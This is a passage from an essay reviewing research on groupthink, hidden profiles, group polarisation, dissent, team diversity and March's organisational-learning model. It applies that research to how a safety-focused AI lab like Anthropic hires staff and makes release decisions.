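Directive leadership is the condition for groupthink with the most consistent experimental support. Four of the laboratory studies Esser reviewed found the effects Janis predicted when leaders were directive, and a fifth had mixed results. In one of them, by Leana, groups had to recommend the order in which a firm should lay off six employees. When the leader stated a preference early, the group proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, though its members privately agreed with the group's choice less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) found that groups with such leaders showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. In the same study, filling groups with people prone to conform made no difference.

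The evidence that procedures help is somewhat weaker. The jury that acquitted the car maker John DeLorean of drug trafficking met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink, but Neck and Moorhead, whose analysis Esser summarises, found none of the symptoms. They attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical way of working. In an experiment by Callaway and Esser, very cohesive groups with no set procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions, but this appeared only when the researchers reclassified the groups by how cohesive the members said they felt.

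It makes sense that leaders and procedures should matter more than closeness. Once a leader has announced an answer, anyone who disagrees has to contradict the boss, and those who agree have no reason to speak. The group then looks for faults in the other options but not in the leader's. Requiring everyone to name an alternative before the leader speaks prevents most of this, however close the members are. Friends may keep quiet to protect their friendship, but they may also speak freely because they trust it to survive an argument. In three of the studies Esser reviewed, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones.

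For Anthropic, this makes Dario Amodei's habits more relevant than the house his colleagues once shared. He shares his thinking freely with the staff and encourages discussion, but the experiments suggest that it matters whether the discussion comes before or after he gives his answer. If he usually answers first, hiring outsiders will help less than it otherwise would, because they will have to contradict the boss as well as their colleagues. But the participants in these experiments were mostly students who met briefly under a leader with no power over their careers, so nobody knows how large the effect would be in a company.

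### Facts that never come up

A group can also decide badly without any pressure to agree, because its members talk about what they all already know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate this with a three-person group choosing between options A and B. There are seven equally good reasons to choose A and four to choose B. Everyone knows all four reasons for B but only one of the reasons for A. The other six are divided among the members, two to each person.

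| | Member X | Member Y | Member Z | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for A that everyone knows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reasons for A that only this member knows | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons for B (everyone knows them) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A against B | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 7–4 |

Suppose each of three group members knows three reasons to choose A and four to choose B, and so prefers B. If they pooled what they know, they would see that A is clearly better. This situation is called a hidden profile, and two things prevent the group from discovering that A is better. A fact that only one person knows is less likely to come up than one all three know, because only that person can mention it. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, in this case B.

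Stasser and Titus had students meet in groups of four to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and each of the others had four. When every member had read the full profiles, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, members had read different parts of the profiles, so most of A's strengths were scattered among them. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although the researchers had warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't. Discussion often made matters worse. In one version, the share of participants who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups that chose A despite the scattered information all happened to include at least two people who had favoured A from the start.

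Later work confirms the pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies of groups facing a hidden profile, where the facts that reveal the best option are scattered among members. These groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups, and they did better when they brought up more of the scattered facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on the facts that every member had, but only how much they discussed the other facts affected the quality of their decisions.

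People with the same training who read the same things will have fewer scattered facts to pool, and the group may lack a fact it needs. Hiring someone who knows that fact is an obvious solution, but the lab then has a hidden profile, and these experiments suggest that the fact will often go unmentioned. Suppose a lab's managers all know four reasons to release a model on schedule, and only a new security engineer knows that the model's logging system failed under a similar load at her last company. She may assume that they already know, or mention it once before the conversation returns to the four reasons, and the lab then makes the same decision it would have made without her.

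The experiments probably exaggerate the problem in some ways, because their designers hid the best option on purpose. In ordinary decisions, the facts that everyone knows often favor the right choice, and colleagues who work together for months have more than one chance to mention what they know.

### How talking makes a group more extreme

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they tend to end up leaning further that way, which psychologists call group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked in small groups with one another, as did people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after.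 The liberals became more liberal on all three questions and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within each group also became less varied.

One explanation is that members of a like-minded group mostly have arguments for the same side, so each hears new reasons for what they already believed. Stasser and Titus use another division of their eleven reasons to show how this can happen. Suppose all three members know the same four reasons for A and all four for B, and each also knows a different further reason for A. Each member starts with five reasons for A and four for B, and after a full discussion has seven for A and four for B. Everyone has become more confident, and in this case they are right to be. People may also adjust their views to stay in good standing with a group whose opinion is stronger than they had realised, even if nobody offers a new argument.

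Polarisation therefore doesn't prove error. The Colorado result is still troubling, because the two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions. If those questions have right answers, discussion must have moved at least one city further from them. Employees of a safety-focused lab talk to one another about AI for far longer than the Coloradans talked about civil unions. If they start out fairly sure that AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it, they will probably become surer of both. Unlike the Coloradans, they also run experiments and read critics, which could slow or reverse this. Their certainty is still poor evidence for either belief, since discussion could have produced it even if the belief were false.

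### When different mistakes cancel out

It is possible to say exactly how much a group gains from having members who disagree, at least when the question has a numerical answer and the group takes the average of its members' estimates. Call the true value *t*, each member's estimate *x* and the group's average *m*. A member's error can be split into two parts:

*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

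Square both sides and average over all the members. The cross term is 2(*m* − *t*) times the average of (*x* − *m*), and that average is zero, because the estimates above the mean balance those below it. Rearranging what remains gives:

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, which measures how much they disagree. This identity holds for any set of numbers. Scott Page, who studies diversity in groups, popularised it as the diversity prediction theorem.

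Suppose the true risk of some failure is 20%, and three people estimate it.

| Estimates (%) | Group average | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 171.7 | 2.7 | 169 |
| 5, 7, 30 | 14 | 164.7 | 128.7 | 36 |
| 5, 7, 90 | 34 | 1,764.7 | 1,568.7 | 196 |

The members of the first group make nearly the same mistake, so averaging their estimates hardly reduces the error. Replacing the third member with someone who says 30% cuts the group's squared error by almost four-fifths, although her estimate is only slightly closer to the truth than his. Someone who says 90% adds far more variety, but her own error is so large that the group becomes less accurate than the original three.

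The outsider doesn't have to be very accurate. With colleagues at 5% and 7%, anyone who says between 9% and 87% will make the group's average at least as accurate as the person who said 9% did. An outsider who says 80% is wrong by 60 points, much more than any insider, but her overestimate offsets their underestimates. The average rises to about 31% and the squared error falls to 114. Someone who says 1% also thinks differently from the rest, but makes the group's estimate worse, with a squared error of 245.

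A differing estimate helps only if it brings the group's average closer to the truth, and a lab rarely knows the truth when it hires. Suppose three founders put a risk at 40%, 50% and 60%, and a newcomer says 5%. Including her lowers the average from 50% to about 39%. If the true risk is 20%, she corrects a shared mistake, and the group's squared error falls from 900 to about 352. If the true risk is 60%, she makes the lab less cautious, and the error rises from 100 to about 452.

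The identity gives every estimate equal weight, which a company is unlikely to do. If the founders decide and the newcomer only comments, her 5% estimate may have no weight. The identity also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. For a catastrophic risk, underestimating is usually worse, so a lab might reasonably prefer to err on the side of caution.

### What like-minded groups do well

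*Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) uses an economic model to explain why firms might want people who agree. Suppose a manager is 90% sure that plan A is right and could leave the choice to an employee. She expects the employee to choose correctly nine times out of ten if he also believes in A, but only one time in ten if he believes in B, in which case she will either make the decision herself or watch him closely. In the model, shared beliefs lead to more delegation, less monitoring, more effort and faster coordination. These are advantages for a lab that has to make many decisions quickly and cannot have its founders check each one. They also help with safety work, because an executive who trusts the safety team's judgement is more likely to let it stop a launch without asking permission.

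In the same model, shared beliefs also have drawbacks. People who share a belief see little point in testing it, so they experiment less and gather less information. The manager's trust in her employee depends only on whether they agree, so she is just as willing to delegate when both of them are wrong.

Beckman (2006), in *The Influence of Founding Team Company Affiliations on Firm Behavior*, studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Founding teams whose members had worked for the same company tended to focus on exploiting what they already knew, and their shared understanding helped them do it quickly, while teams drawn from many companies tended to explore new ideas. The firms best placed to grow had some founders who were former colleagues and some who came from elsewhere. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so by Beckman's account they should have been quick to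 act and less inclined to explore, though their varied education may have made up for some of that. But the founders Beckman studied had chosen one another, so their choice of colleagues may reflect a strategy as well as shape it. Beckman also looked at growth, and a team that helps a start-up grow would not necessarily know when to stop.

Familiarity can help a group uncover facts that only some members know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups evidence about a crime and asked them to name the culprit. Strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence. When the crucial clues were divided among members, groups of people who knew one another did better, and so did groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. The familiar groups pooled their information instead of merely combining their opinions, as the strangers did. This is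 evidence that knowing one's colleagues helps, but it is little evidence about the effect of sharing their beliefs, since acquaintances don't necessarily agree. The result suggests that a lab should give outsiders time to get to know people before judging whether they have anything to contribute.

### Selecting for "value-alignment"

Effective altruists have argued about this trade-off for years, because their organisations often try to hire people who are "value-aligned". The essay *What actually is “value-alignment”?* argues that people in the movement usually use the term to mean accepting a particular package of philosophical, political and methodological views, rather than just wanting to do as much good as possible. The movement is less varied in its philosophy than professional philosophers are. In its own 2019 survey, 81% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that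 only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong, compared with under a quarter of the philosophers in the 2009 PhilPapers survey.

Critics inside the movement accept that people who agree work together more smoothly. But they argue that an organisation attempting something as uncertain as improving the long-run future will make mistakes and needs people who notice them. If it keeps hiring people who already agree, its staff find it harder to recognise their shared assumptions, and anyone who questions the basic aims seems to have misunderstood them.

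The mechanism is plausible, and it resembles what some reports suggest about Anthropic's interviews. But agreement alone doesn't show that it is occurring. People in effective altruism may share conclusions because good arguments persuaded them, because they selected one another, or both. A better test is whether members know the strongest objections to their views and can say what evidence would change their minds.

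A defender of the labs could also reply that it matters what a group agrees about. Several of Janis's groups were complacent. Admiral Kimmel's staff thought Pearl Harbor was safe, and Kennedy's advisers thought the landing in Cuba would work. The founding cohort of a safety-focused lab agrees that something may go terribly wrong, which gives its members a reason to look for problems. If they are mistaken, they will waste money on precautions, but that is usually better than overlooking a real danger. This is a good reply to the claim that a group obsessed with danger must be as reckless as one that ignores it.

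It covers only one of the beliefs these founders share. They also believe that a careful company should build the dangerous technology and that theirs is careful enough. Esser describes the political scientist Paul 't Hart's distinction between groups that avoid facing a likely failure and groups that are overconfident about a chance of great success. A lab can be alarmed about AI and overconfident about itself. Alarm can also make a group more reckless. Johnson's advisers kept sending troops to Vietnam partly because they feared the spread of communism. If everyone at a lab fears that a careless rival will build superintelligence first, they may all agree to go faster.

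## Does adding someone who thinks differently improve a group's decisions?

One person who doubts that a careless rival is about to win might stop a safety-focused AI lab from convincing itself that it must race. Laboratory experiments give this idea some support. Groups solving a puzzle with a right answer find it more often when they include a dissenter or a social outsider, sometimes even if that person is wrong. But in real workplaces, varied teams on average perform hardly any better than uniform ones.

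### A dissenter who is wrong can still help

A group might benefit from a dissenter because the dissenter is right. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement also helps when nobody is right. They gave groups of three students another hidden profile task, choosing a long-distance pilot for an airline. Candidate C was the best of four, with seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good points and six bad. But each student saw all the good points of A, B and D and only two of the bad points for each. For C, each student saw only three of the good points and all three bad ones. In pretests, 87% of people with the full information chose C, compared with 11% of people with the partial version.

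The students stated a preference before they met, and the researchers used these preferences to form some groups that began with a disagreement and others that did not. Each group had the same facts spread among its members, except in a comparison condition where every member had all the facts.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
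| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Arguing for longer led twelve groups to choose candidate C, even though none of their members had wanted C at the start. Groups that began in agreement talked for about 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts they had, while groups that began with a disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. In one unanimous group, the members announced their preferences and stopped without mentioning any facts. Members who disagree about A and B have to give reasons, which brings up both candidates' weaknesses and leads members to compare them with the other candidates. Disagreement also made people less inclined to keep repeating the facts that suited their own favourite.

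The evidence that wrong dissent helps is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and would not have been if one fewer of the disagreeing groups had chosen C. Stasser and Titus did not find the same benefit in 1985: 12% of the groups to which they gave conflicting information chose the best candidate, against 24% of the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiment produced too little real disagreement, because people given conflicting facts often still preferred the same candidate. That is plausible, but only one of the two experiments found a benefit, and only barely.

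Dissent had a larger and more certain effect when the dissenter was right. These students had no more information than their colleagues and could not prove that C was best, but they kept the group discussing it. Some of them may have been better judges, since the researchers could not randomly assign who would see merit in C.

Groups of three with one dissenter did as well as groups split three ways, with about 43% succeeding in each case. This may not mean that a lab needs only a few outsiders, because one person in three is a large minority, while an outsider at a lab may be the only one in a meeting of twelve.

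### An outsider who brings no new facts

The students in the pilot experiment differed in their opinions of the candidates. In 2009 Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale tested how a group reacts to someone from a different social group. They recruited members of fraternities and sororities, American student clubs that inspire strong loyalty, and had three people from the same club start work on a murder mystery. According to Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009), a fourth person from either the same club or a rival one joined about five minutes later. The researchers also varied how many of the original members (none, one or two) agreed with the newcomer about the culprit.

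Groups with a newcomer from a rival club named the right culprit more often, but their members were less confident in the answer and thought they had worked together less well.

According to the news site Silicon Canals, groups benefited from newcomers from rival clubs even when the newcomer's opinion was wrong. Phillips attributed the gain to how the original members responded, rather than to the newcomers asking harder questions or knowing more. For example, one member might suspect the gardener while her two friends suspect the nephew. If the newcomer also suspects the gardener, the member is siding with an outsider against her friends. She doesn't want them to associate her with the outsider, so she carefully explains how the evidence led her to the gardener. Her friends want to know why one of their own disagrees, so they look at the evidence again.

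If the newcomer comes from her own club, she has no such worry and may stop thinking once someone backs her up. *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, an earlier version of the study, reports a result that fits this explanation. People who agreed with a newcomer from their own club felt reassured but performed worse than those who didn't agree.

This also explains why confidence fell as accuracy rose. People judge a discussion partly by how smoothly it goes, and a careful argument among friends is awkward. A lab that asks its staff how well a meeting went might therefore learn little about how good the decision was, or even draw the wrong conclusion.

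Phillips and her colleagues gave every group a newcomer, so they could measure the advantage of a stranger over a familiar type of person, but not the effect of adding a newcomer. The newcomer from a rival club most resembles a hire from outside a lab's social network. The result suggests that someone from outside the founders' social circle could make a lab's decisions more careful even if they shared all its beliefs. The benefit may fade as the stranger becomes a friend, which could happen within weeks at a company where people eat lunch together, but the experiment was too short to test this.

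Samuel Sommers found a similar effect of mere presence in mock juries considering charges against a black defendant. Before deliberating, just over half of the white jurors on all-white juries voted to convict, compared with 34% of the white jurors on mixed juries, according to the Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision making, study finds* (2006). The black jurors' arguments can't explain the gap, because deliberation hadn't begun. Sommers thought that white jurors in mixed groups were more anxious not to appear racist. That motive is specific to race, and it is hard to see what would replace it when a payments engineer joins a team of physicists. The juries also reached similar final verdicts whatever their composition.

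An outsider who does bring new facts may have less success. Silicon Canals also covered a June 2026 experiment in which Sydney Phlegar and colleagues had two strangers chat online for five minutes before a third person joined them to choose a pilot. When one of the original pair held the crucial facts, 28.7% of teams chose the right candidate. When the newcomer held them, Silicon Canals reports, only 15% did. The experiment included 370 teams, but the task was ten minutes of typing and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. If both this result and the fraternity result are right, a newcomer can make colleagues think harder without getting them to use what the newcomer knows.

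### Real disagreement and assigned disagreement

If disagreement is useful, a lab could try to get it without hiring anyone by asking an employee to play devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this with authentic dissent. Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive, and each learned that two others agreed with her in favouring a low sum. In some conditions another person, B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to argue it. B's arguments were scripted and identical in both cases. Participants who faced a devil's advocate still tended to think of further reasons for their original view, while authentic dissent did more to make them consider the case from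 other angles.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. People who faced the authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced any of the three. Being asked to disagree apparently weakened the effect of an argument, even when the person making it already believed it.

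In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. Colleagues can wait for a devil's advocate to finish, but they have to deal with an authentic dissenter, who may change their mind or refuse to.

A devil's advocate is probably better than no dissent, though worse than someone who really disagrees. Nemeth measured how individuals responded to dissent, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that people may respond differently in a live discussion. They also cite reviews in which appointing a devil's advocate improved group decisions.

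A lab that rejects every applicant who doubts that a careful company should build frontier AI can still assign an employee to argue the doubters' case before a big decision. Nemeth's results suggest that colleagues will mostly respond by rehearsing why they are right.

### Can variety beat ability?

Scott Page, who popularised the diversity prediction theorem, made a bolder claim with Lu Hong in 2004. In their model, a randomly selected team of problem solvers could outperform a team of the best individual problem solvers. Many people have since cited this result as mathematical proof that organisations should value diversity over ability.

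Hong and Page's problem solvers were computer programs that searched for the largest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a ring. Each program had three step sizes between 1 and 12. One with steps of 2, 5 and 11 checked the numbers 2, 5 and 11 places ahead, moved whenever it found a larger one, and stopped when none of the three was larger. The next program then continued from there. The programs that did best alone tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. A random team had more varied steps, so when one program got stuck, another could often move on.

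They also proved a general theorem. Its main assumptions are that even the best solver sometimes gets stuck, and that for every answer short of the best one, some solver in the pool can improve it. Suppose solver A reaches the best answer from eight of ten starting points, and solver B reaches it from only five but never gets stuck where A does. Ten copies of A still fail from two starting points, while A and B working together reach the best answer from all ten.

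In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society that the theorem has little content. The proof uses a pool of solvers so large that the team of the best ones consists of copies of a single solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random team is so large that it contains everyone needed to get past every wrong answer. The theorem therefore compares a team that must sometimes fail with one that can't fail. Thompson thought it wrong to present this as mathematical support for diversity in real groups, and her description of the proof seems accurate.

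Hong and Page's simulation is separate evidence, because its best team is not a set of exact copies. According to Silicon Canals, Lukas Wallrich reproduced the result in 2022, but researchers who varied the problem found that it holds less widely than Hong and Page originally suggested. The modest lesson is still that a second expert who fails in all the same places as the first adds little, and someone less able may add more.

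For an AI lab, this lesson applies better to skills than to beliefs. Everyone in the model recognises a better answer as soon as someone finds it, because every answer has a numerical score. An engineer who claims that the lab's backups don't work can test this by trying to restore one in front of her colleagues. But she can't run a similar test to show that the lab should delay a release by three months, and colleagues who disagree may have a different idea of what counts as better.

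### The averages across real teams

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. A journal had accepted their plan before they began collecting data systematically, so they had less room to choose methods that gave the result they wanted. They left out studies of students unless the students were doing something like running a real company.

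The researchers distinguished three kinds of diversity. Demographic diversity covers characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. Job-related diversity covers job function and tenure. Cognitive diversity covers education, values, personality and intelligence. All three correlated positively with performance on average, but each correlation was below 0.1, which the researchers considered too small to be substantial.

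Van Dijk and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in 2012 from 146 studies. Wallrich and colleagues list the 2012 averages as −0.02 for demographic diversity, 0.05 for job-related diversity and −0.01 for "deep-level" diversity (roughly the cognitive kind). Only the job-related figure was reliably different from zero.

The correlation between team diversity and performance can be converted into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better. If diversity and performance are jointly normal, that chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

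| Kind of diversity | Correlation with performance | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic (van Dijk and colleagues) | −0.02 | 49.4% |
| Deep-level (van Dijk and colleagues) | −0.01 | 49.7% |
| Job-related (van Dijk and colleagues) | 0.05 | 51.6% |
| Upper limit for all three averages (Wallrich and colleagues) | 0.10 | 53.2% |

A group's diversity predicts its performance only slightly better than a coin toss would. Even the small correlations may not reflect an effect of diversity, since successful companies might find it easier to recruit widely, and managers might put together more varied teams for harder problems.

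Diversity had a more positive correlation with performance when the work was complex or required creativity, and in cultures where people are less accepting of large differences in power. Much of the work at an AI lab is complex or requires creativity. The review *Fostering Creativity in Intercultural and Interdisciplinary Teams* mentions an analysis of 104 samples in which job-relevant diversity had a correlation of 0.16 with innovation. That raises the chance of winning the bet to about 55%. But a team that is good at thinking of new products is not necessarily good at deciding to delay one.

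Wallrich and colleagues also expected a team's time together to matter, but found that it made no substantial difference. This counts against the hope that diverse teams generally start badly and improve as people get used to one another, though we can infer little from it about any particular team.

### Why the large effects shrink

The experiments and the workplace averages probably differ mostly because they measured different things. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made sure that members of some groups disagreed about the decision they had to make. Workplace studies usually record people's degrees or departments, which don't reliably indicate their opinions.

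This alone could make a large effect almost disappear. Suppose mixing two professions raises the chance that a team really disagrees about a decision from 30% to 40%, and disagreement raises the chance of a correct decision from 7% to 26%, as it did in the pilot experiment. Uniform teams would then be right 12.7% of the time and mixed teams 14.6% of the time. If half of all teams were mixed, the correlation between being mixed and being right would be about 0.03. Someone who saw only that number would conclude that diversity hardly mattered, even though disagreement almost quadrupled a team's chance of being right.

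The experiments also used tasks that were unusually favourable to disagreement, since a group gains most from arguing when the best option is hidden. When the obvious choice is right, a team that argues for 26 minutes instead of 15 wastes 11 minutes. *Composition considerations for fluid teams* reports one analysis in which single-gender teams did better on simple tasks and mixed teams did better on difficult ones, a difference that averaging across the tasks would hide.

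Diversity also has drawbacks that experiments are often too short to capture. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found more social categorisation, or sorting colleagues into "us" and "them", in demographically diverse teams. In an analysis by Triana and colleagues, summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, teams with varied personalities, values and cultures had somewhat more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together somewhat less well (−0.13), but performed about as well as other teams (−0.01). They may have gained enough from their variety to offset these problems. In Phillips's experiment, a little discomfort made people work harder on a murder mystery, but the same discomfort every day for a year might make them avoid one another.

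Newcomers can disrupt a group even when nothing else about them is different. *You Can’t Put Old Wine in New Bottles* describes an experiment in which people had to coordinate their choices. Groups without newcomers averaged 6.85 and groups that received newcomers averaged 5.86, where higher numbers meant better coordination. Members of groups with newcomers also trusted one another less. A lab that more than doubles its staff in nine months will face this problem regardless of what its recruits believe.

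Publication bias might also explain part of the gap, because journals are more likely to print a small experiment with a surprising result than one that found nothing. Wallrich and colleagues checked for this bias and concluded that their main averages held up. But their check covered workplace studies, so the bias could still affect the laboratory experiments, several of which used few groups. The true benefit of a dissenter may well be smaller than the published figures.

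The workplace averages are strong evidence that hiring from a wider range of professions will not, by itself, noticeably improve a lab's decisions. They are much weaker evidence against the dissent claim, which concerns people who disagree about the decision itself, because none of the categories Wallrich and colleagues used measures that kind of disagreement. Someone who wants to improve a lab's decisions should therefore care less about the variety of its staff's former employers than about how often people disagree in its meetings.

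### Choosing a pilot and releasing a model

Deciding whether to release an AI model differs from these tasks in ways that matter for dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that their job was to find out which. The session took about 100 minutes, and the researchers could mark the group's answer right or wrong immediately. People at a lab may argue about a release for weeks without agreeing on what would count as a right answer, and they may never learn whether they found it.

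Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, which everyone at the lab would consider too high if they knew it. One employee warns her colleagues, and they overrule her. Nineteen times out of twenty nothing happens, and they conclude that she was too nervous. If they delay the release instead, they see the revenue they lost but not the accident they may have prevented. In the pilot experiment, a dissenter who was right could persuade the group by collecting the facts. Here, her colleagues will usually learn from experience to ignore her, even though she is right. An outsider who thinks the lab is too cautious has the same problem, because the lab can't tell whether a delay prevented a disaster.

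The pilot experiment also required a unanimous decision, so two students could not outvote the third. That rule gave a dissenter considerable power, which may explain some of the extra discussion. Executives at a lab can go ahead even if a new employee disagrees. The students also had little to lose by changing their minds, while lab employees may have spent a year on the model in question and own shares whose price depends on it.

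Some of the benefit could remain despite these differences. Disagreement made people talk longer and mention more facts, which can happen even when a question has no known answer. Jurors in Sommers's mock trial, like a lab deciding whether to release a model, had no way to check their decision. The presence of black jurors changed white jurors' initial votes but had little effect on the verdicts. Outsiders might likewise make a lab's meetings more careful without changing which models it releases or when.

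Some parts of a release decision depend on predictions that people can check later, such as whether attackers will get past a particular safeguard within a month. A lab could ask everyone in the meeting to write down a probability before and after the discussion. Preferably, it would assign outsiders to meetings at random. After fifty such questions, it could compare how much closer to the truth people moved in discussions with and without an outsider. This would test the dissent claim on forecasts about safeguards. It would not show how large a risk of catastrophe is worth taking, which an outsider by belief and the founders may disagree about.

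## Do newcomers change the organisation, or does it change them?

An outsider who argues with everyone at a lab in her first month may agree with them by her second year. The dissent claim holds only if newcomers keep their views long enough for colleagues to learn from them. The dilution claim holds only if those views spread, either because newcomers persuade their colleagues or because enough people like them arrive. Both claims are weak if recruits quickly adopt the lab's views. Simulations of hypothetical organisations show what might determine whether newcomers change an organisation or conform to it.

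### March's model

An organisation has to balance searching for new possibilities (exploration) with using and refining what it already knows (exploitation). March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated how socialisation affects that balance. Each part of his model has a rough counterpart in a lab.

| Part of the model | How it works | Counterpart in a lab |
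|---|---|---|
| Reality | 30 questions, each with a right answer of 1 or −1 | Facts about AI, whether or not anyone knows them |
| People | 50 people, who start with random answers of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) | Employees |
| The code | One official answer to each question, all 0 at the start | Policies, training and what everyone takes for granted |
| *p*₁ | The chance per round that a person adopts the code's answer to a question where theirs differs | Speed of socialisation |
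| *p*₂ | How readily the code changes to match well-informed people | Leaders' willingness to learn from staff |
| *p*₃ | The chance per round that a person leaves and a recruit with random answers takes their place | Turnover |
| *p*₄ | The chance per round that the right answer to a question flips | Change in AI itself |

The code, which is not software, changes only in response to people who have more right answers overall than it does. On each question, *k* is the number of these people who disagree with the code minus the number who don't. If *k* is positive, the code's answer stays the same with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k* and otherwise switches to the majority's. A large, united group of well-informed people will therefore usually change the code, while a narrow majority may take longer.

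Nobody in the model observes reality directly. People copy the code, and the code is updated to match well-informed people, so mistakes can pass in both directions. If nobody leaves, everyone ends up with the same answers as the code, and learning stops even if some of those answers are wrong.

### One belief, two rounds

Suppose a lab's code includes the belief that a safety filter works in every language, but the filter fails in Welsh. Three employees, Ana, Ben and Carla, have beliefs that are more accurate overall than the code. Ana and Ben know that the filter fails in Welsh, while Carla believes that it works. Two of the three disagree with the code and one agrees, so *k* is 1. Let *p*₂ be 0.5, and let the code change before the people do in each round. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the three employees' beliefs remain more accurate overall than the code.

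In round one, the code has a 50% chance of changing to the right answer. If it does, Ana and Ben keep their view and Carla begins to learn from the code. If it doesn't, Ana and Ben each adopt the wrong answer with probability *p*₁.

In round two, the code can change only if both of them still disagree with it, because if even one has switched, most of the well-informed people now agree with the code.

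| | Slow socialisation (*p*₁ = 0.1) | Fast socialisation (*p*₁ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the code is right after round one | 50% | 50% |
| If it is still wrong, chance that Ana and Ben both still disagree | 81% | 1% |
| Chance that the code is right after round two | 70% | 50% |

Fast socialisation helps if the code changes in round one, because Carla then has a 90% chance of learning the truth immediately, compared with 10% under slow socialisation. But if the code doesn't change in round one, a fast-socialising lab has almost certainly lost its chance to correct it, because Ana and Ben have probably both adopted the lab's belief. The lab will then go on believing in its filter until someone else notices the mistake.

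March ran his full simulations 80 times for each setting and found the same pattern. Organisations learned by far the most in the long run when the code learned quickly from people and people learned slowly from the code. When people learned quickly, the organisation ended up knowing more if the code learned slowly. This is probably because a fast-learning code copies the early majority view, and everyone adopts that majority's mistakes before anyone can correct them. So if a lab's recruits adopt its views within weeks, having leaders who change their minds quickly may not make up for it.

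March also mixed fast learners (*p*₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (*p*₁ = 0.1). The mixed organisations ended up knowing more than uniform ones with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge but the fast learners gained most from it, so nobody has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly. A sceptic who resists a lab's assumptions may help her colleagues more than herself, and may also find it harder to get promoted.

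### Why ignorant recruits can help

Turnover gives an organisation another source of variety. In March's model, recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, yet moderate turnover improved the organisation's code (its shared beliefs) when socialisation was fast. The benefit came from the recruits' differences, because the code already contained most of what long-serving staff knew.

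A calculation from March's rules shows how this can happen. Suppose socialisation is fast, and the code is right on 20 of the 30 questions and does not change for a while. A recruit with random answers is right on about ten.

| | Recruit's average score out of 30 | Chance that she scores higher than the code |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 10 | Almost none |
| After one round | 19 | 9% |
| After two rounds | 19.9 | 3% |

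A new recruit doesn't influence the organisation's code, its set of shared answers, when she arrives because she is wrong about too much. After one round of learning she has adopted most of the code's answers, but she may have kept one of her own that is right where the code is wrong. If so, her answers are now more accurate than the code's and can be used to correct it. A round later she has probably given up that answer too. The recruits who help are therefore those who have learned nearly everything the organisation can teach them but don't yet agree with all of it. There are few of them and they don't stay useful for long, so the organisation needs a steady supply of new recruits.

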